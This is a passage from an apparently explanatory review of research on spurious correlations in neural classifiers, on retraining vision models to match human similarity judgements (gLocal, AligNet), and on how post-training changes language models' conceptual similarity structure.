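| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

The same restrictions made ordinary training much worse. When a network can't fit every example, errors in the smallest groups affect the average least, so ordinary training leaves its errors there. The stronger penalty didn't help BERT on a task with pairs of sentences, but early stopping raised the result of group-robust training to 77.7%.

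Accuracy also tends to drop more from training images to new ones when a group is small. With the strong penalty, it dropped 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. The added term is about eight times larger for a group of 56 images than for one of 3,498.

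The main drawback of group-robust training is that it requires a group label for every training image, so someone has to identify the misleading cue beforehand and record it for thousands of images.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a much cheaper repair, which they call deep feature reweighting. It leaves the network's representations alone and replaces the readout:

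1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the data, misleading cue included.
2. Discard the readout and freeze every other layer.
3. Run a smaller set of held-out images through the network and record their representations. This set must contain equal numbers from each group.
4. Fit a new linear readout to those representations.

The researchers repeat the fourth step ten times with different balanced samples and average the weights. They also add a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero, because the representation has more numbers (2,048 in ResNet-50's last representation) than a small set of images can constrain.

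They compared the method with the others on four benchmarks. In CelebA, the classifier must tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and only 1% of the images show blond men. In MultiNLI, it must tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are common in the contradictions. In CivilComments, it must tell whether an online comment is toxic, and the misleading cue is the mention of groups such as Muslims or women.

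| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Balanced subset | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | Not given |
| Group-robust training | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| New last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Replacing one layer therefore works about as well as group-robust training of the whole network, though it is three points behind on MultiNLI. The new layer has a slight advantage in this comparison because it is trained on the validation images, while group-robust training uses them only to choose settings. But group-robust training needs group labels for the whole training set.

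Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Kirichenko and colleagues calculate this average by weighting each group by its share of the training data, where the background matches the type of bird 95% of the time, so a network that stops using the background must lose some average accuracy. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the system will be used on images with mismatched backgrounds, such as a duck on grass.

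### Represented but underweighted

A linear readout can only reweight features already in the representation. The new readout's success therefore suggests that the ordinary network had learned to represent the bird, and that its original readout gave too much weight to the background.

Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation by applying the same repair to networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% after ordinary training and 90.6% after group-robust training. (The 68.8% differs from the earlier figures because each research team used its own training settings.) Replacing the last layers changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. If group-robust training had produced better representations of birds, its advantage should have remained after the replacement. None of the specialised methods kept a lead of more than one or two points on any of the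 six datasets they tested.

Changing the images instead of the network gives a similar result. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% when the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%.

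On Waterbirds, this is mostly due to pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new readout to an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 using the balanced validation images, without training the network on the Waterbirds training set, and it reached 88.2%. A larger network, ConvNext Large, reached 94% this way and 94.3% after fine-tuning. The researchers note that its pretraining categories included many of the same bird species, and they advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a network learns features. The result is still relevant to overriding a pretrained bias because it shows that pretraining can supply the right feature even when fine-tuning rewards the wrong one.

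The network also still represents the background. A linear classifier could identify the background from a fine-tuned ResNet-50's representations with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%, and fine-tuning didn't consistently make this harder. A developer who reused the repaired network's representations for another task, with another unbalanced dataset, could easily reintroduce the old mistake. In terms of the four tests, the new readout does well on inputs that break the correlation but leaves the internal structure unchanged.

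### When a new readout isn't enough

Reweighting fails if the representation lacks the right feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. The object determined the correct label, but the digit matched that label in 95, 99 or 100% of the training images. At 100%, the networks relied entirely on the digit and got every image in the worst group wrong. A new readout could still recover the object from the representation if it was another handwritten digit or a piece of clothing, but not well if it was a photograph of a car or truck. At 99%, the readout could recover the car or truck too. The networks apparently learned to tell cars from trucks only when the digit didn't match the label in at least a few training images.

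A feature can also be present in earlier layers but fade before the last one. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore fit the new classifier to selected features from every layer. They report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. This method may recover information that a new last layer can't use, but it can't create a feature that no layer computes.

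Better pretraining can also improve features. Izmailov and colleagues compared dozens of networks and found that those with higher average accuracy usually had higher worst-group accuracy after the repair too. This held for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. The highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.2%. On satellite photographs of buildings and land use, which look little like ImageNet images, the best network reached only 50.6% accuracy in its worst region of the world. Part of that gap may be because the test photographs were more recent than the training ones.

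Retraining also changed little on the chest X-rays. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the network already weighted its features correctly there. If so, differences in accuracy between patients with and without drains come from something that retraining the readout can't fix.

Balanced data can also be hard to obtain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out images work considerably better than reused training images, so a developer has to set aside examples from the rarest group before training, when there may be only a few dozen. The developer must also know what the groups are. Later work by Qiu and co-authors (2023), which Kirichenko and colleagues describe, avoids group labels by giving more weight to held-out images on which the network has a high loss. But a blurred photograph or a wrong label can also cause a high loss. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly every method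 in this field uses group labels to choose its settings, even if it trains without them.

Fitting a new readout has less effect on a network's reliance on texture. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted one to the repainted photographs that Geirhos and colleagues had used, the network's shape-bias score rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training every layer on the same photographs gave a score of 81.4%.

### Biases that survive fine-tuning

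A misleading cue may also come from pretraining, so a developer could check every image in the fine-tuning dataset and still end up with a biased classifier. The lemma on features that don't vary predicts this for a model with two weights, and Salman and colleagues give a more general version. In a linear classifier, each training image changes the weights only along the direction of that image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 numbers, so fine-tuning on 1,000 images leaves the pretrained weights unchanged along at least 149,528 directions.

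To see whether real networks behave similarly, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a ResNet-18 on the altered dataset, and fine-tuned it on other datasets that contained no squares. They then measured how often adding a square to an image turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On every dataset they tried, this happened more often than in networks whose pretraining images had no squares. The effect was weaker when they fine-tuned every layer than when they retrained only the last one, but it didn't disappear.

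More squares in pretraining made the original network more sensitive to them, but strangely, the fine-tuned network's sensitivity showed no clear trend. A developer therefore can't assume that a rare quirk of the pretraining data is harmless.

The researchers next added squares at random to the fine-tuning images, so that the square no longer predicted anything. This counter-evidence removed the bias completely when every layer could change, but only partly when just the last layer could. The result seems to conflict with the success of last-layer retraining on Waterbirds. The difference may arise because a square alters many of the same numbers that encode the animal, so a linear readout can't discard the square without losing some information about the animal. Backgrounds and birds may be easier to separate.

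Cues that occur naturally behaved in much the same way:

- Networks that had pretrained on photographs in which dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people remained highly sensitive to people after fine-tuning on photographs with no people in them.
- A network that had learned from mostly old men and young women kept associating men with old age after fine-tuning on women alone. With only the last layer retrained, the association persisted even when the new data had equal numbers of men and women, old and young.
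- ImageNet networks that the researchers fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 still reacted to yellow circles and chain-link patterns, though CIFAR-10 contains neither tennis balls nor fences. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 didn't react to them.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They agree that fine-tuned models can inherit bias from misleading correlations and from groups underrepresented in pretraining, but they found that relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data could correct it, often with a negligible loss of performance. The two papers can be reconciled because Salman and colleagues' failures came mostly from data that lacked the cue or from training that could change only one layer. Their own correction succeeded once they supplied counter-evidence and let the whole network change. A developer still has to know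 which cue to vary, and a cue such as tennis balls is easy to overlook when preparing a small dataset of animal photographs.

### Better scores with the same shortcuts

Developers often check a repair on a second dataset, assuming that a shortcut learned from the first won't work there. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption with language models that answer questions by finding the answer in a passage. The models were trained on SQuAD, where they can learn, for example, to expect the answer in the first two sentences or close to words from the question.

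For each of seven such shortcuts, the researchers split the test questions into those where it helps and those where it doesn't, then compared the model's accuracy on the two sets across 100 random samples. They estimated the gap cautiously, subtracting the high end of the harder set's range from the low end of the easier set's. If accuracy is 85 to 88% on the easier set and 70 to 74% on the harder set, the gap is 11 points. Part of the gap may reflect real differences in difficulty, since later answers could be harder for anyone, so the researchers also calculated it for human annotators. They report accuracy on the harder set as well, because a model could close the gap just by getting worse at the easier questions.

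Existing repair methods could reduce reliance on a chosen shortcut. But this often lowered scores on other question-answering datasets, and some models scored much better on those datasets while relying on the shortcut more. This seems to be because the datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on the other datasets relied on the same cues to a similar degree.

For a bird classifier, the equivalent mistake would be to test a repair on new photographs in which ducks are again mostly on water. The new photographs have to break that correlation. Training on inputs that break the correlation also helps. Training on AdversarialQA, a set of questions that people wrote to fool a model, was one of the most effective ways to reduce the known shortcuts.

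## Retraining vision models on human similarity judgements

Most fixes for a model's reliance on misleading backgrounds or hospital markers require someone to know which cue is at fault. Human similarity judgements allow a broader correction that doesn't require identifying the cue. People compare pictures of ordinary objects, and researchers then adjust a model until its similarity structure is closer to the human judgements.

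### Picking the odd one out

In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. The choice is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not for a knife, a table and a candelabra. Because people don't rate similarity with a number, differences in how they would use a rating scale don't matter.

Researchers can give a network the same test by computing the similarity of each pair of representations and counting the image outside the most similar pair as the network's answer. Guessing gives an accuracy of 33.3%.

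Much of this work uses THINGS, a database with images of 1,854 kinds of nameable object. The full set of similarity judgements has 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, which cover less than 0.5% of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets of objects.

People often disagree, which limits how accurately any model can predict their answers. If 60% choose the knife, 30% the table and 10% the candelabra, any single answer can match at most 60% of them. The highest accuracy possible given this disagreement is called the noise ceiling. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) reports a noise ceiling of 67.2% for THINGS, which Hebart and co-authors estimated from 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets.

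### Larger models were not consistently closer to people

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested many different pretrained networks on the THINGS dataset. Larger ImageNet models labelled photographs more accurately, but their similarity structure was not consistently closer to human judgements. Across all networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy was only 0.099. Architecture also made little difference. The training objective and data mattered more, and networks trained on images with text, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, matched human judgements substantially more often.

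Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* that a network can label ImageNet images correctly without placing tabby cats closer to other cats than to raccoons. Training a network to match images to captions also leaves such distances largely unconstrained, because once a group of images is far enough from the rest, its exact position hardly affects the loss.

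In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) split the similarity structure of each of 162 models into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in other models. Models with more of the widely shared dimensions predicted human similarity judgements better, but neither size nor performance explained why some models had more of them. Human raters found a common meaning in 80% of the most widely shared dimensions and no recognisable theme in 78% of the least shared ones. The least shared dimensions contributed about as much to a model's similarity structure, so they may help explain why models judge similarity differently from people, for example by placing a lizard near a leaf.

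### Changing the broad structure and keeping the neighbours

If a representation contains the right information in the wrong proportions, a linear transformation should help, as it did in the lizard example. Peterson and colleagues stretched each axis separately. The transformation x′ = Wx + b, with a full matrix W, can also mix the axes.

To fit W and b, the researchers convert the similarities S of the three pairs in a triplet into probabilities. The probability that images a and b are the closest pair among i, j and k is

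p(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

Similarities of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training raises the probability of the pair that people left together.

Fitting the matrix W to the judgements alone badly distorts the model's original representation. For a CLIP model that represents each image with 768 numbers, W has 589,824 entries, but the judgements cover only one image of each kind of object. They contain no information about how two photographs of cats should compare, so the fitted matrix can change the distances between such photographs arbitrarily. After this "naive" transform, only 12.2% of ImageNet test images kept the same nearest neighbour.

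The solution that Muttenthaler and colleagues propose, called gLocal, minimises

(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ‖W − wI‖²

L_global penalises disagreement with the human choices. In the last term, I is the identity matrix and w is the average of the diagonal entries of W, so this term pulls W towards a matrix that scales every axis equally. The constants α and λ set the balance between the terms.

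L_local protects existing neighbours. For each ImageNet image i, the researchers turn its similarities to the other images into shares:

σ_ij = exp(S_ij/τ) / Σₖ exp(S_ik/τ)

They compute these shares before and after the transformation and penalise the difference. With a small τ, nearby images receive almost all the weight. If an image has similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 to three others and τ is 0.1, the shares are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0007. The distant image can move a long way without much penalty, provided it doesn't become a close neighbour.

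With gLocal, 76.3% of the images kept their nearest neighbour. The researchers then tested the new representations on other tasks. In few-shot learning, a classifier got only five labelled examples of each category. In anomaly detection, the system got examples of one category and had to flag images of anything else. Guessing scores 50 on this task, and perfect detection scores 100.

| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Original | Naive transform | gLocal |
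|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy on new THINGS images | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Average five-shot accuracy | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Average anomaly-detection score | 90.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |

The naive transform and gLocal agreed with people equally often, so closer agreement with human judgements doesn't by itself make a representation more useful. But the content of the judgements still mattered. Fitting gLocal to deliberately wrong answers either changed nothing or made performance on the other tasks much worse.

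gLocal didn't consistently help networks that had trained only on ImageNet. The researchers suspect that these networks don't represent some of the concepts people use, in which case no linear transformation could supply them.

### How AligNet retrains the whole network

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) changed the networks' own weights. Fine-tuning directly on THINGS caused overfitting and usually made a network worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example each, so they built AligNet, a much larger set of simulated human similarity judgements.

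They began with a large version of the image-and-text model SigLIP as the teacher and fitted a linear transformation to its representations, with the same penalty as in gLocal for departing from plain rescaling. They used the estimated probability that people would choose each pair in a triplet as the target, which captures how divided people are. The transformation raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%.

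The researchers then ran ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs through the teacher and grouped those with similar representations into clusters. For each new triplet, they drew two photographs from one cluster and the third from another. Random triplets, which usually contain three unrelated things, gave consistently worse results. For 10 million triplets, they used the teacher to estimate the probability that each of the three pairs was the most similar. These probabilities are soft labels, whereas a hard label would give only the most similar pair.

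Finally, they trained other pretrained networks, the students, to reproduce the soft labels by minimising

(1/B) Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ* − θ‖²

Here p is the teacher's probability for a pair, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all three pairs in each of the B triplets in a batch. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the teacher gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a student that treats all three pairs as equally likely has a divergence of 0.30. A student that gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 picks the right pair but has a divergence of 0.17 because it is overconfident. The second term keeps the student's weights θ close to their pretrained values θ*.

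The main comparison used seven students, all vision transformers. Three of them (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L, from smallest to largest) had been trained on ImageNet labels. CapPa had been trained to write captions, DINOv1 and DINOv2 on images without labels, and a smaller SigLIP on images with text.

### Results at three levels

To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people, with five answers per triplet. This dataset, Levels, has three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets show images from three different categories, fine triplets show three images from the same category, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another.

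| Triplets | Students before | Students after | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 35.5–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 40.8–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4–93.7% | 93.1–94.2% | 89.2% |

On coarse and class-boundary triplets, the students' final scores were higher than the level of human agreement. This doesn't make them better judges than people, because the two measures use different comparisons. The researchers score a model against the most common of the five human answers, but they measure human agreement by comparing each person with the majority of the other four. If three people pick the knife, one picks the table and one picks the candelabra, human agreement on that triplet is 60%, while a model that picks the knife scores 100%.

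The student models improved most on coarse judgements, where ViT-L rose from barely above chance to the best score of all the students. On class-boundary judgements, the relative gains ranged from 0.6% for ViT-L, which already scored 93.7%, to 32% for CapPa, which had the lowest starting score.

Fine-grained judgements improved less, and DINOv1's score did not change. Any improvement is surprising, because the teacher had seen no human comparisons of images within a category. On older sets of similarity ratings within single categories, agreement rose for animals and cars, but AligNet made no apparent difference for fruit, furniture or vegetables. The researchers suspect that THINGS contains too few examples of these three categories.

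The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. People took longer to judge triplets on which they disagreed. Before training, the students' uncertainty on coarse triplets correlated with human response times at about −0.01 to 0.18. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.48 to 0.51.

For comparison, the researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 language model that also takes images, on the same triplets. It scored 61.3% on both coarse and fine triplets. Its coarse score was higher than any student's before training and lower than every student's afterwards, while its fine score was within the students' final range.

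### Moving the lizards

The example of the lizard near the leaf simplifies a finding about ViT-B, which originally represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. After AligNet training, it represented lizards as closer to other animals and further from unrelated categories.

The same kind of change occurred across ImageNet. Images in the same narrow category moved closer together relative to other pairs, images that shared only a broad category moved closer by less, and images from different broad categories moved apart. In ViT-B, the changes generally went in the same direction at every layer the researchers examined and were larger in later layers. Retraining therefore changed the similarity structure within the network, not just the readout.

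The new structure also usually helped classifiers learn from very few examples. The researchers trained a linear classifier on top of each frozen student, before and after AligNet training, using one labelled image per category. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of student and dataset. It also rose consistently on tests in which a classifier learned "dog" from some breeds and had to recognise others.

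Retraining with AligNet raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify. The gains were smaller on two other kinds of unfamiliar input, blurred or noisy images (1.8 points on average) and sketches and sculptures (1.4 points), and SigLIP models became slightly worse at both.

### How much of the gain comes from people

The students learned from SigLIP as well as from human judgements, so SigLIP alone might have improved them. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this by repeating the training with a teacher they had not fitted to human judgements. They also tried freezing each student's weights and fitting only a linear transformation.

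| Accuracy on coarse triplets | Original | Linear transformation only | Unaligned teacher | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 35.5% | 41.8% | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| CapPa | 43.0% | 66.7% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 68.2% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% | 57.8% | 55.9% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 66.1% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

After learning from the human-aligned teacher, all seven students agreed with people more often, by 8 to 19 percentage points. This is good evidence that the human judgements helped. But ViT-L made about two-thirds of its improvement when it learned from the unaligned teacher instead. It also outscored that teacher, which scored 50.2%, so the way the researchers chose the triplets may have helped too.

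For CapPa and SigLIP, a linear transformation did about as well as retraining every layer. These two models apparently represented the broad distinctions already and only needed to weight them differently. ViT-L gained 6 points from the transformation and 33 from AligNet, as one would expect if its final representation lacked some of the necessary features. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the transformation learned from 1,854 images and AligNet from more than a million.

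The researchers also compared the distances between images inside ViT-B after training with each teacher. Images of the same narrow category moved about 1.7 standard deviations closer together with the human-aligned teacher, but about 1.8 further apart with the unaligned one. Images that shared only a broad category moved closer by similar amounts with either teacher (about 0.75 and 0.83), so the lizards' move towards other animals may be partly due to SigLIP.

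To check which version was closer to human judgement, the researchers chose 200 pairs of images on which the two versions of ViT-B disagreed strongly. They asked 49 people to rate how similar in meaning the images in each pair were. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities in the human-aligned version and at −0.12 with those in the other. The test favoured AligNet somewhat, because the researchers told people to ignore superficial visual features, and THINGS judgements mostly measure similarity of meaning.

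The evidence for the practical benefits is weaker. When learning new categories from one example, student models trained with the human-aligned teacher did better than those trained with the unaligned one in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset. These differences were much smaller than the students' total gains, and the researchers attribute a large part of the improvement to the teacher model and their training method. The same could be true of ImageNet-A. Higher accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much the human judgements contributed.

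### Whether the new structure would last

All these classification tests kept the students' weights frozen, so they don't show whether the new structure survives further training. Fine-tuning every layer on an ordinary labelling task might erase some of it, because a model can learn to label lizards and dogs correctly without keeping their representations close together.

It's also possible that later training would leave the structure mostly intact, because labelling doesn't penalise it. The experiments on counting letters are some reason for caution, because small models quickly recovered an old ability once training rewarded it again. AligNet's penalty also keeps the weights near their pretrained values, which might make it easier for the model to return to its earlier structure. A direct test would be to fine-tune an AligNet student and its original version on the same new task, with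 every layer free to change, then measure both again on Levels.

### One set of distances for everyone

AligNet moves a network towards the average judgement of the people who took part. The researchers acknowledge that similarity judgements may vary between individuals and cultures, and that human judgement has flaws a technical system shouldn't copy. If most people grouped whales with sharks, a student network could learn to do the same. Soft labels preserve some of the disagreement, but they can't show whether it comes from two groups with different concepts or from everyone being unsure.

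Similarity judgements also depend on the purpose of the comparison. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with images of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignores context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. When people also see a picture of a deer, they pick the canoe, because the other two images contain animals.

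Suppose the coordinates for "animal" and "vehicle" are (1, 0) for the dog, (0, 1) for the canoe and (1, 1) for the cart. If the features have weights a and v, the weighted similarity is a between cart and dog, v between cart and canoe, and zero between dog and canoe. The dog is the odd one out when v is larger, and the canoe is when a is larger, so no fixed pair of weights gives both answers.

Born and colleagues therefore calculate the weights from the context image. The similarity of images i and j in context c is

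s = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the adjusted representations of the two images and A_c is a matrix that a small network computes from the representation of c. In effect, each context stretches and mixes the axes in its own way. This improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a version without context. The gains appeared in SigLIP, DINOv2 and an ImageNet-trained transformer, and in the AligNet versions of all three.

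The size of the improvement partly reflects how the researchers built the test. In the original experiment, people saw one image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. The researchers turned each answer into triplets by combining the two chosen images with an unchosen one, which became the odd one out. A model that isn't given the central image lacks the information people used to choose. Fixed distances to the central image could also explain many of these answers, so the result is not strong evidence that the distances change.

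However, Born and colleagues cite older evidence that people's similarity judgements depend on context. Tversky (1977) argued against treating similarity as a distance, both for this reason and because the judgements can be asymmetric. Nosofsky (1986) found that distances can match human judgements very well if each context has its own weights. An AligNet student gives each image only one position, so it can't regroup the cart when a deer appears. Context-dependent weights make this possible without further changes to the student.

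## Language models' concepts before and after post-training

AligNet changed vision models by training them on human similarity judgements. Post-training has other aims, but it can also change which things a language model treats as alike. Two recent studies seem to disagree about the direction. One found that post-training brings models' concepts closer to people's, while the other found that it makes models worse at predicting what people do.

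### Closer to human similarity judgements

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 models on 128 objects from THINGS, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. An algorithm used the answers to build a map with 30 coordinates for each object, placing objects close together if the model had often called them similar. The researchers then rotated, shifted and scaled this map to fit one built from human odd-one-out choices. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the human map that the model's map accounts for.

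Instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests, scored significantly higher than the other models. In a regression that also included model size, training data and architecture, instruction tuning had the largest coefficient, 0.13 on the R² scale. The researchers found the same pattern with 213 emotion words.

For four models, they could also compare successive stages of post-training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference training then makes it more likely to give the better of two answers. A third stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems.

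| R² with the human map | Before post-training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | Not tested |
| OLMo 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| OLMo 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.358 | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.424 |
| Average | 0.269 | 0.333 | 0.372 | 0.360 |

Llama is the only model that got worse in the first stage, but its row is doubtful. In the researchers' full ranking, the score of 0.358 belongs to Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B. Tulu 3 is a post-training recipe, so this is probably not a model from before post-training. Without Llama, the averages for the first three columns rise more clearly, from 0.24 to 0.34 to 0.38. In the last stage, OLMo 13B changed little and OLMo 7B lost about two-thirds of what it had gained.

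### Worse at predicting individual responses

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used a much broader test in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. Each record is a transcript of one person's session, with the instructions, questions and answers in order. The researchers gave models these transcripts and measured the probability the models assigned to each answer the person gave. The score is the negative logarithm of this probability, so a lower score means a better prediction.

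Researchers compared base models, which have only had pretraining, with post-trained versions in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison. The average difference, measured as Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores), was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning and 0.07 for training that added images. Even 0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect, so the consistency of the decline is more notable than its size.

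The loss has also grown over time. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 and 0.04 in Qwen2.5 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. It was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human habits of thought, including mistakes, from text, and that post-training replaces some of these habits with correct answers.

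### How far the measures explain the disagreement

One difference is that the first score depends only on which answer a model gives, while the second depends on how confident the model is. Suppose 70% of people choose the same answer to a question. A base model that assigns this answer a probability of 0.7 averages 0.61 on the second score. A post-trained model that assigns it 0.95 averages 0.93, which is worse, although both models favour the same answer.

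Greater confidence can't be the whole explanation, because it alone wouldn't change how often the models pick the most common human answer. In experiments with a fixed set of choices, Binz and colleagues found that the post-trained models were also less accurate.

The format of the test probably matters too. Studdiford and colleagues asked direct questions, which instruction tuning prepares a model to answer. A base model is trained only to continue text and may respond erratically. If two models had the same similarity structure but one answered half the questions at random, that model's map would be noisier and its R² lower.

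Several scores in the ranking look like this kind of failure. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.104, and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.459. The larger Gemma 3 27B scored 0.143 before instruction tuning and 0.460 after. It would be surprising if models this capable represented the similarities between objects so poorly. fastText, an older and much smaller system that stores one fixed list of numbers for each word, did notably well on the same test. The researchers could read its map directly from those lists, without having it answer questions.

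The second study's format may instead have favored base models, because continuing a transcript is close to what they do in pretraining. Binz and colleagues also tried the chat format that post-trained models are trained on, but it made those models' predictions worse.

The studies also cover different behaviour. A map of 128 objects averages over thousands of people, whereas Psych-201 tests predictions of individual choices, many of them about gambling, rewards or economic games. Psych-201 includes judgements of word similarity, but these are in the broad language category with tasks such as free association and judging grammar, so the large loss in that category doesn't show that similarity judgements got worse.

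The two studies conflict least where their models overlap. In Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, Studdiford and colleagues found large gains from instruction tuning, while Binz and colleagues found losses of only 0.02 and 0.04. The larger losses came from Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, for which Studdiford and colleagues have no matched pairs. The two results are compatible, but settling the matter would require testing the same models on the same similarity judgements in both formats.

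### Variety and typicality

A model can move closer to the average person while losing the differences between people. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used language models to simulate populations of people and compared the variation within each simulated individual with the variation across the population. This comparison matters for disputed categories because different concepts can produce the same totals. If 60% of answers call a tomato a fruit, the population may contain two concepts, with 60% of people always giving that answer and 40% never giving it, or one uncertain concept, with every person giving it 60% of the time.

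No model matched the variety in human concepts. Models trained further on human or AI feedback generally showed less variety than versions trained only to follow instructions. This fits both of the larger studies, since a narrower range of answers could match an average map well and still predict individuals badly.

Averages can also hide mistakes about unusual members of a category. Psychologists call an item typical if people consider it a good example of its category. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), which tests language models against classic human typicality data, gives an orange as a typical fruit and a squash as a less typical one. Studdiford and colleagues found that models' positions for typical objects were closer to the human ones. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), which uses Italian categories, tested whether models could tell which of two items was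 more typical. Llama 3.1 70B was almost 20% more accurate when the two differed greatly in typicality than when they were close. These results compare different items, so they don't show what post-training changed. But they suggest that a better average score is weak evidence of how a model treats unusual items, such as a squash or a lizard that looks like a leaf.

### Causes, answers and representations

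Each stage of post-training brings new examples, a new objective and often a new conversation format, so comparing a model before and after can't separate their effects. Comparing stages of the same model removes differences in architecture and pretraining, but if a score rises after preference training, the cause could be the objective or the subjects of the examples. Even a narrow dataset can change behaviour well outside its subject. Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that developers document too little about their training data for researchers to test its effect.

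Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human responses from some of the experiments in Psych-201. It predicted responses better than its base model, even in experiments it was not trained on (d = 0.28). The losses in Psych-201 are therefore not an unavoidable result of post-training, and the direction of the change depends on what the training rewards.

Neither comparison shows whether the model's internal structure changed. Studdiford and colleagues call their maps representations, but they built them from the models' answers and did not examine activations. If instruction tuning only taught a model to reflect in its answers similarities it already encoded, its map would still improve.

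*Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) derives choices on triplets of words from the internal representations of pretrained and instruction-tuned models, and also asks the instruction-tuned models directly. The instruction-tuned models also failed on some of the triplets where the pretrained models' representations disagreed with most people. Instruction tuning evidently left some mistaken similarities in place, though a few examples can't show how many.

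### Training on ratings of sensory experience

Experiments with a chosen dataset give better evidence about causes. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a known weakness of language models, which represent poorly how people experience things through the body. They used human ratings of English words from 0 to 5 on eleven scales. Six scales cover senses such as sight and taste, and five cover movements of body parts such as the hands and mouth.

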